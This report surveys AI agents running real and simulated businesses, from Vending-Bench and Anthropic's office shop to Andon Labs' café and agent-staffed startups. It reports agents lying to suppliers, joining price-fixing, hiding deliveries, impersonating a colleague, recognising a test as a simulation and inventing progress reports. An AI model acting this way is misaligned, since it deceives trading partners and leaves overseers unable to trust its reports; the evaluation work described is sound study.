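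Work inside an organisation may be harder for agents than a self-contained project. The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. Part of the difference may be that a freelancer's brief contains everything needed for the job, whereas an employee often has to work out what the organisation wants.

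For *TheAgentCompany*, an earlier test from December 2024, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a simulated software firm with internal websites and a chat program, and used language models to play the agents' colleagues. The best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of the 175 tasks in programming, project management, personnel and finance. One agent could not find the colleague it needed in the chat program, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's. The models are so old that these results are now mainly of historical interest.

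### A year in charge of a simulated vending machine

Running a business differs from finishing a project because a bad order in March can leave no money for stock in June. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Andon Labs founders Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, tests whether a model can keep making sensible decisions over a long period. Early models sometimes failed completely. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as though its deliveries had arrived when they had not, failed to stock the vending machine, and looked for a support team that did not exist. It then emailed that the business was closing and complained about "unauthorized fees" when the daily charges continued.

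The current version is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The run ends if the agent misses the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Its score is the money in its account at the end of the year, averaged over five or six runs.

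By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score at $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for the smaller GPT-6 Sol. It also reports that running the model for the simulated year cost $810 for Astra and $104 for Sol. After these fees, the two finish less than $400 apart, so an owner would have little reason to pay for the larger one.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. That is four times the best model's score, although an ordinary shopkeeper might earn far less. The gap is closing, as the top score has risen by about $820 a month.

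Claude Fable 5.2, the best model on the freelance projects, came twelfth on this test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that it recognised the test and remembered details from the paper that describes it. It suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were traps and that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It also bargained weakly and ordered quantities too small to get wholesale prices. The score may therefore understate how well it would run a real machine with real suppliers.

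Competition also lowers the scores. When Andon Labs gave GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 a machine each at the same location, Sol's average fell from $14,428 to $10,530, and the other two earned less as well. Real founders face the same problem when their competitors have the same tools.

Other researchers have since built simulations of larger businesses. *AutoVend* (2026) tests agents on vending operations of different sizes and lists other benchmarks that simulate a supermarket, an online shop that sells abroad, and up to four online stores that share a warehouse.

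### Lies to suppliers and agreements on prices

Under the instructions for Vending-Bench 2, the only measure of an agent's success is its final bank balance. Several models tried to raise their balances dishonestly.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs observed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
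| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing in all six of its games against other agents |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate deliveries, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged the lower amounts. In another, after its supplier refused a discount, it told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices it had asked for, and the competitor matched them.

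Petersson said Claude models "love to do price cartels, which is illegal", according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. He added that Anthropic had taken the findings seriously. One of Anthropic's Mythos models went further and made a rival dependent on it for wholesale supplies so it could dictate the rival's prices. GPT-5.5 behaved almost faultlessly and won its round by charging less.

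The best-performing model was not dishonest, so a high score did not require dishonesty. Agents may also be less dishonest in real businesses, since lying to a simulated supplier harms nobody and Fable 5.2 had identified its test as a simulation. But an owner can't count on that, and conduct improved in some new releases and worsened in others. Opus 5.5 turned down about thirty opportunities to fix prices, whereas its predecessor had taken part in price-fixing. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Upgrading the model behind an agent may therefore make the agent better at negotiating but less honest.

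### Anthropic's office shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested the same job in the real world by having an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, acted as its wholesaler.

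Claudius lost money. Its largest loss came from selling metal cubes, which Anthropic's staff had requested as a joke, for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into discounts, and it gave some items away. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free.

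Claudius also did not reliably learn from its mistakes. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and said it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a while it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and on 1 April it said it would deliver orders in person wearing a blue blazer.

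Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, and it refused orders for dangerous ones. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but that better tools and instructions could probably fix many of the failures.

### Which changes made the shop profitable

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. The business expanded to four machines, two in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

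Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, so it can't say exactly how much each one contributed. It thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow a procedure. When someone asked for a new product, the agent now had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Previously, it had immediately quoted a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its stock records also began to show what it had paid for each item, and it could collect payment from customers before ordering.

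Adding a manager was less useful. Anthropic put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius and gave it sales targets to enforce. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. The shop may have started making money despite its manager. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Both ran on the same model and shared its weaknesses.

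A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, worked better. Its job was clearly separate, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. This suggests that a company of agents would gain more from dividing the work than from having one copy of a model supervise another.

People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. They also approved every purchase, because Anthropic had not given Claudius a way to pay, and they saved the agents from bad decisions. Claudius and its manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later date, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted a false claim about the votes in an election for chief executive and announced that an employee had won. Anthropic does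 not say whether its profit figures account for the model's running costs or all the time its staff spent on the shop.

The sums were also small. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and others close to the industry by August 2025, with total sales of just over $14,000. That is about $2,000 per machine.

Later accounts of the machines report mixed results. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) quotes Petersson as saying that after six months the one at Anthropic was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". After a year, he doubted that people could do much better. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a machine that went bankrupt after reporters persuaded the agent to give away all its stock. That machine was at the Wall Street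 Journal, where Anthropic had invited the staff to try to break it. Anthropic's own employees had grown tired of pestering their agent for bargains. An agent that makes money from friendly customers could still go broke among people who are trying to cheat it.

Agents also had trouble when too many customers made requests at once. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists at Fortune asked an Andon Labs agent to obtain supplies. It refused requests for guns and marijuana and was not fooled by a forged letter on hotel paper. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the event. The goods arrived just in time.

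### Andon Market in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop with far higher costs. The company signed a three-year lease on Union Street at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company payment card and internet access. Luna had to set up the shop and make a profit. According to *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026), Luna designed the brand, commissioned a mural, chose the stock and set the prices and opening hours. The shop sells books, candles, prints, games and its own branded goods.

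Luna also hired two full-time workers, who greet customers and fill the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay. Customers have to phone Luna to complete a purchase. This isn't technically necessary, but Andon Labs wants people to experience paying an AI.

The shop had made sales but no profit by mid-August, Stan reports. A month later, the local news site SFGate visited and found no customers, nothing useful on the shelves and a business that was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's summary.

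The shop, a boutique that sells books and candles, would be hard for even a talented human manager to run at a profit. If each of the two workers costs $4,000 a month, the fixed costs, including rent, come to $15,500 a month. If the stock costs half its sale price, the shop has to sell $31,000 worth of goods a month, or more than $1,000 a day, to break even.

In August the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People had a large part in the dismissal, though headlines presented it as the first time an AI had fired someone. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna warned the worker and arranged extra training, but the worker kept arriving late. Andon Labs then told Luna to search its records for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and the company's staff reviewed the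 recommendation and carried it out.

Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The agent was more lenient than a person, which is the opposite of what critics of algorithmic management such as Jerry Davis fear. But it seems to have been lenient because it forgot its policy, and such an agent could just as easily forget a rule that protects the worker.

### The café in Stockholm

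Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026. Its manager was an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini at first. People make the coffee and serve the customers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Mona also advertised for staff, and about 30 people applied. It passed over those with doctorates in favour of people who knew how to make coffee. Kajetan Grzelczak, who had four years' experience, got the job after a video call in which he heard only a voice.

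Mona handled everyday ordering badly. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff. It ordered too much bread on some days and none on others, so sandwiches came off the menu. According to the Andon Labs account that Willison (2026) quotes, it also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thinks the agent forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted into the text it could process at one time.

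The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that by early May the café had taken in about $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of just over $21,000. Landymore describes this drop as more than $16,000 in spending, but if the café's revenue went back into the same account, it had spent about $22,000. Much of this went on one-time setup costs, so it shouldn't all be counted as a loss from selling coffee.

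In June, a screen on the café's wall showed that 18,486 kronor (about $1,700) remained of the initial 300,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The balance had been falling much more slowly since early May, as one would expect once the setup costs were paid, but the café was still losing money.

By then Andon Labs had switched Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two models ran the place. Grzelczak noticed that Mona now checked the stock down to the last box and asked why customers hadn't bought cinnamon buns. On the day of the visit, though, most of the menu was unavailable, including cinnamon buns, which Mona had not ordered. It had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody could let the driver in.

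In its first weeks, the café had an estimated 50 to 80 customers a day, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026). Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November it was recording fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the fees for running Mona equalled or exceeded revenue. The café probably lost most of its visitors once the novelty wore off. Andon Labs has presumably put in more money, since the café had almost run out in June and was still open five months later.

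The café's main problem is a lack of customers, not the AI fees. Nine purchases at $8 each bring in $72, which would not pay one barista for the day even if the AI were free. Those sales could not support a human manager either, who would cost far more than Mona does.

### Whether the AI or the shop is to blame

The losses are hard to interpret because there is no comparable shop or café run by a human manager with the same premises and budget. New cafés often lose money in their first months under human owners too, and Andon Labs, not the AI, chose the locations and the lease.

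Publicity distorted the results in both directions. Curious visitors bought coffee they would otherwise have bought elsewhere, and people who wanted a funny story tried to trick the agents. Andon Labs also wanted to see what the agents would do without help, so it let them make mistakes that an ordinary owner would have stopped.

The models running the two businesses were also behind the best available. The latest known are Claude Sonnet 4.6 at Andon Market, as of August, and GPT-5.5 at the café, as of June. In the vending simulation, GPT-5.5 finished with $7,524, about half of GPT-6 Astra's balance. A newer model would probably run the café better, though Fable 5.2's twelfth place suggests that the most capable model overall may not be the best at running a shop.

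Some of the failures are clearly mistakes even without a comparison, such as buying eggs for a café that has no stove or forgetting a policy one has written. In many of the worst errors, agents lost track of earlier decisions or of the physical premises, and this happened with models from different companies. Newer models and better records may fix the problem with earlier decisions. Keeping track of the premises may be harder, because an agent that works through messages and cameras depends on somebody to tell it, for example, that the door is locked.

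The agents found suppliers, obtained permits, hired competent people and kept businesses open for months, while people did the physical work and stepped in when things went wrong. AI therefore manages both the shop and the café, but neither is close to having no human staff.

Vending machines would make a fair test of an AI agent relatively cheap. A company with 100 of them in similar offices could choose 50 at random for the agent to manage and leave the rest with their usual managers. It would need to record the AI fees and all the time people spent helping the agent, because an extra $50 a month in earnings isn't worth three extra hours of staff time.

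### Online businesses without a shop floor

According to Lichtenberg, Petersson said at Fortune's conference in June that agents do better when the operation is simpler, and joked that nobody had yet found a way for software to control a coffee maker. An online business doesn't need to control such equipment, and it avoids most of a shop's rent and wages. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents running on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. Their ideas include a translation service with next-day delivery and a shop for printed funeral programmes.

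By 5 December 2026, 15 of these businesses had made a total of 12 sales, and ten had sold nothing. All 15 were losing money. Their losses ranged from $18 to $503, at the funeral printer, and totaled about $2,700. The businesses are probably only weeks old, so some may still find customers. The results so far are similar to those of the software architect in Chengdu, who used AI to launch two products that nobody used.

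## Companies set up with AI agents as staff

In June 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff began building HurumoAI, a startup in which every executive and employee except himself was an AI agent. He recorded the experiment for his podcast, *Shell Game*. Ratliff's agents had to build a new product and then find users and investors for it, whereas Andon Labs had given its agents a shop or a café to manage.

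### How HurumoAI's agents worked

Ratliff created five agents. Kyle was the chief executive, Megan ran sales and marketing, Ash ran technology, Jennifer handled personnel and Tyler was a junior salesman. The Online Journalism Awards' *Shell Game* lists Lindy, Retell AI and ElevenLabs among the tools behind them. Lindy, a platform for building AI employees, gave each agent an email address, a phone number and an account on the chat program Slack. Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student who does AI research, helped Ratliff connect the parts.

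Each agent's memory was a Google document that recorded everything it had done. Ratliff said in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026) that Kyle's grew to about 300 pages. The agent consulted it during conversations, but neither Ratliff nor Bohacek could reliably control which parts it used.

Ratliff had hoped the agents would build the company almost unaided. But they did nothing until something triggered them, such as an email, a Slack message or a calendar alert, so he had to set up triggers for all their work.

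Once triggered, the agents handled some long tasks well. Kyle could find hundreds of investors interested in AI, put them in a spreadsheet and email each one a pitch in about 15 minutes. The agents did worse when a task required judgment. If a user suggested a new feature, the agents would start building it without considering whether it was a good idea. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that jobs like this took more of his time than doing them himself.

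Their product was Sloth Surf, a website for people who are about to waste time online. A user types in what they were going to watch or read, and an AI agent looks at it for them and emails a summary. Ratliff says the agents wrote all the code. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* that they had a working prototype within three months.

### Invented progress and endless conversations

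Ash once told Ratliff that the app's performance on phones had improved by 40%, although nobody had done any development work. Kyle claimed the company had raised a seven-figure investment. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff estimated that about 10% of what the agents told him was made up.

If false reports look the same as accurate ones, a 10% error rate creates far more than 10% extra work. When agents send 50 reports in a week and five are false, the owner has to check all 50 to find them. At HurumoAI, Ratliff had to do this checking.

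The memory documents made the problem worse. Ratliff had given Kyle only a basic role, but when he asked about its background, it made up a degree from Stanford. The claim went into Kyle's memory document, and Kyle repeated it as fact from then on. Strangers could add false memories too. If someone mentioned a made-up trip with Kyle, it would agree that they had a great time, and the trip would go into its record. Ratliff regularly had to delete such entries.

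The agents also had trouble ending conversations, because each message triggered the others to reply. When Ratliff joked on Slack about a company offsite, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours about venues and dates, which cost $30 before he shut them down. He later limited how often each agent could reply.

Ratliff then hired a human intern, Julia, and had Megan supervise her. An AI avatar had interviewed the candidates, who all knew they would be working with agents. The agents gave Julia tasks and forgot about them. Jennifer once sent her 11 messages in a minute asking how she was. Megan fired her by voicemail, then contacted her on Slack as though she still worked there. Bohacek suspected that Julia had worked out the agents' weaknesses and was taking advantage of them. Julia said she felt less judged by the agents than she would have by human colleagues.

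### HurumoAI's users and finances

Sloth Surf opened to the public in early November 2025. It had a couple of hundred users shortly before the podcast season began and 2,000 by mid-November, according to Shell Game's *Launch* (2026). Many of the new users were probably listeners. The app was free, and Ratliff was paying Lindy nearly $1,000 a month.

Kyle's pitches to investors failed, partly because the company had no revenue. One investor ended a video call after learning that the founder was an AI, and called it "a bit disrespectful".

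In the season's last episode, in January 2026, Ratliff had an AI clone of himself take over his check-in call with Kyle. The clone announced that HurumoAI was now "officially an all AI agent company". This was partly a joke, and nothing suggests that Ratliff gave up legal responsibility for the business. Rock-Torcivia reports that, as of 6 May 2026, HurumoAI had some users but still no revenue or investment.

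Ratliff doubted that the agents had made the startup more efficient than human colleagues would have, though they cost far less. This is one person's account of a system he and a student built in 2025. Newer models would probably do better, but in February 2026 he said he had seen no fundamental improvement in agents working as everyday employees, even though AI had become much better at programming.

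### An app that an agent designed and advertised

Listen Labs sells software that interviews consumers with AI. In July 2026 it published an account of an experiment in which an intern told an agent to create a "viral app", using the company's interviews to find out what people wanted. The app also had to use new AI models that generate images. Listen Labs' *Our intern built the first zero-person business* describes what the agent did over about two weeks:

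- It interviewed 200 people about everyday frustrations and identified about ten recurring problems.
- It came up with ten product ideas for each problem and tested all 100 in further interviews.
- It built LooksMax, an app that rated people's appearance from a photo. In tests, 78% of people thought such a score was harmful, and 75% hesitated or refused to pay the $1 fee.
- It turned the app into StyleFits, which recommends outfits, haircuts and colours. The price was $3 for eight reports, with the first one free.
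- It made advertisements, tested the wording and ran them on Meta's platforms.

The agent ran about 2,000 interviews, and StyleFits gained more than 400 paying customers. Those customers spent $1,293 in total, or about $3 each, so most of them probably bought a single set of reports. The advertisements cost $2,000, or about $5 per paying customer, so StyleFits lost roughly $2 on each one before other costs.

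The other costs could be much larger. The agent used 163 million tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. It also used Listen's own product for free. An outside founder who paid even $5 per interview would have spent $10,000 on research for an app that took in $1,293.

Staff at Listen had to do two things the agent could not: pass the identity check for a Meta advertising account, which required a selfie and an official ID, and enter the secret keys that connected the app to its payment system and database. The agent wrote up such jobs as tasks, and an employee carried them out. Listen does not say whether anyone approved the advertising budget.

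The agent also lost track of its own research. An early study had suggested that people needed to trust the product before they would pay, but the agent ignored this when it built LooksMax and rediscovered it several studies later. Agents at Andon Labs' shops similarly forgot earlier orders and policies.

Listen has a commercial interest in the result, since it concluded that agents need feedback from interviews like the ones it sells. But it published the loss, which makes its account more believable than most. StyleFits also sold ordinary consumers a product that had nothing to do with how it was made.

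### Felix Craft sells AI to people who want AI

The best-known self-described "zero-human company" had much higher revenue. In early 2026, the entrepreneur Nat Eliason set up an agent called Felix Craft using Anthropic's Claude and OpenClaw, free software for running agents. The agent's goal was to make $1 million. It had its own X, Stripe and bank accounts, according to OpenClaw Report, an unsigned website.

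Felix's first product was a 66-page guide called *How to Hire an AI*, priced at $29. The agent built a website for it and connected the payment system overnight. It then opened Claw Mart, where people buy and sell ready-made instructions for AI agents, and offered to set up agents for businesses at $2,000 plus $500 a month. Two other agents handled customer support and sales enquiries, and passed difficult cases to Felix. Each night, Felix reviewed the day's conversations to find where Eliason had intervened and work out how to manage without him next time.

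The Next New Thing, a newsletter whose author has known Eliason for years, interviewed Felix and published a breakdown of its revenue.

| Source of revenue | Total since launch |
|---|---|
| Felix's own sales on Claw Mart | $80,991 |
| The guide and ready-made agent personalities | $76,444 |
| Claw Mart's share of other sales | $19,512 |
| Polylogue, another product | $470 |
| **Total** | **$177,417** |

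All but $470 of the revenue came from products for people who want to use AI agents. OpenClaw Report suggests that most customers had seen Eliason's popular posts about Felix and wanted an agent of their own. Nobody has surveyed them, but most of the revenue probably depended on interest in the experiment. Sales could fall quickly once the publicity fades, as seems to have happened at the café in Stockholm.

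Felix's revenue figures are better documented than most founders' claims, but they don't fully agree. OpenClaw Report gives a total of about $195,500 by early March 2026, with $100,570 from Stripe payments and $94,973 in ether, a cryptocurrency. It calls the ether revenue in one place and part of the company's treasury in another, and does not explain what people bought with it. Enthusiasts had also created a cryptocurrency token named after Felix, so some of the ether may have come from speculation.

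On 4 March, the host of Bankless' *Building a Million Dollar Zero Human Company with OpenClaw* (2026) said Felix was 10% of the way to its goal. That would be $100,000, which matches the Stripe payments alone.

A much larger figure, $300,000 a month, also circulates and appears in the title of Trends.vc's *Zero-Human Companies*. That is more than Felix had earned in total by early March. Felix may have earned that much in a later month, when a popular interview brought it more attention, but no breakdown of the figure has surfaced.

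TrustMRR, a website that displays companies' revenue using data from their payment accounts, verified the revenue. Payment data makes sales hard to invent, but it doesn't show who the customers were, what the company spent or who did the work. Felix's running costs were about $1,500 a month, so the business was almost certainly profitable if the cost of Eliason's time is left out.

Eliason set the strategy, sent Felix voice messages about problems, and reviewed its original posts on X before they went out. He presumably also handled legal matters, banking and tax. His reputation brought in customers. Trends.vc lists Felix among the zero-human companies but describes it, more accurately, as "Nat Eliason's one-person company".

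### Plans, platforms and the lack of audits

Several other companies say they have automated a whole business or soon will. The investment firm Bee Partners says that Feltsense, one of its portfolio companies, has agents that start small companies and have already earned revenue without human direction. But Bee Partners' *Feltsense* is promotional material and does not identify a startup that outsiders could examine. Ben Broca's company, Polsia, sells a similar service, and most of its customers' businesses probably earn very little.

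In late 2025, the General Intelligence Company of New York raised $8.7 million and said it planned to be the first to demonstrate a software company run entirely by agents, in 2026. It acknowledged that AI could not yet run a business. No such demonstration is publicly known.

In July 2026, Skyfall AI announced that it wanted to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it, including pricing, marketing, customer support and finance. People would gradually do less of the work (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*). The plan could produce better evidence because an existing business has accounts from before the AI took over, which HurumoAI and Felix lacked. But a single before-and-after comparison could still mislead, and Skyfall would have to report how many hours its own engineers put in.

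As of early December 2026, no independent audit of a company staffed by agents is publicly known. Zinner (2026), in *We Went Looking for the Agentic Web*, searched for agent-run operations that outsiders could check. To qualify, a site needed an agent that had a continuing job, made decisions with consequences and left a detailed record. Only a handful qualified. Many others called themselves autonomous without showing how much their agents could decide, and most published no history of the agents' decisions or mistakes.

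Zinner runs a newsletter in which an AI agent does much of the routine work and he decides what to publish. His search for companies with AI agents as staff was informal and could have missed private ones.

### A building without workers is a different thing

A company can automate a factory or warehouse and still have staff elsewhere. Since 2001, robots at the Japanese robot maker FANUC have built other robots for weeks at a time with nobody on the factory floor, but FANUC employs thousands of people to design, sell and repair the robots and to run the company.

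Andon Labs' café is almost the reverse, because an AI manages it while people make the coffee. A company could automate either its management or all its physical work and still need people for the other.

### Who answers for a company that agents run

An AI agent is not a legal person and can't own shares or be sued, so the company itself owes the debts and employs any staff. Its owners normally lose only what they invested. But a founder can still be personally liable for fraud, for a loan they guaranteed or, in the United States, for deliberately failing to hand over tax withheld from wages. The tax risk remains even if the founder lets an agent handle the payroll.

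The rules on who may run a company vary. Delaware, where many American startups incorporate, requires every director of a corporation to be human. Britain requires at least one human director. American limited liability companies (LLCs) don't need a board, and their owners can agree on almost any system of management. Since 2021, Wyoming has let algorithms manage certain LLCs.

An AI agent doesn't need legal personhood to make a contract on a company's behalf. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, software can form a contract that binds the company using it, even if no person reviewed the contract. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ordered the airline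 to pay.

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that an LLC could exist with no human members. A person would form an LLC as its only member, adopt an operating agreement that commits the company to follow a piece of software's decisions, and then resign. If the company survived the resignation, only the software would control it.

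The main difficulty is that many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. Delaware's law lets the agreement set a different period for finding a new member, but a court might not accept a period so long that nobody ever had to join. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, rejects Bayern's interpretation in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) and argues that existing LLC laws do not give AI systems an indirect route to legal personhood.

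Lynn LoPucki, the legal scholar whom Jerry Davis quotes, agrees with Bayern and thinks governments would struggle to stop such companies. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to a place with looser rules. States also compete for registrations, so they have a reason not to tighten their laws.

Even if Bayern is right about LLC law, a company without people would run into practical obstacles. The US tax authority requires a new business to name a responsible individual when it applies for a tax number, and banks generally want to identify whoever controls a company. StyleFits met a similar obstacle when Meta asked for a selfie. A person could sign up and then leave, or lend their name, but a bank that found out might close the account.

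Some states have passed laws against AI personhood, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. These laws may not affect Bayern's method, since the legal person in it is the company. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 addressed AI-run companies more directly by proposing to bar AI systems from owning property or serving as directors, officers or managers.

### Where each company stands

Each company described here has a known person or an ordinary company behind it, so none depends on Bayern's theory. The last column of the table uses the kinds of business set out at the start.

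| Case | Who did the work | Who decided | Who is legally responsible | Profit | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HurumoAI | Agents, with Ratliff, a technical adviser and briefly an intern | Ratliff, with agents deciding some daily matters | Ratliff, presumably | No revenue by May 2026 | AI-native firm |
| Felix Craft | Agents, with Eliason reviewing posts and promoting the business | Eliason on strategy, agents on daily operations | Eliason and his company | Probably profitable, but without audited accounts | Between an AI-native firm and an AI-managed business |
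| StyleFits | An agent, with staff for identity checks and account keys | An agent, within a goal that an intern set | Listen Labs, presumably | Loss of at least $707 | AI-managed business |
| Andon Labs' shop and café | Agents and human shop workers | Agents, with Andon Labs able to step in | Andon Labs | Both losing money at the last report | AI-managed business |

StyleFits came closest to a fully AI-staffed company. Its agent chose the product, the price and the advertisements, and the known human help was mostly setting up accounts. With those accounts already open, a similar agent might run such an app for weeks without help. Listen's experiment was too short to show whether an agent could also handle refunds, complaints and a tax return.
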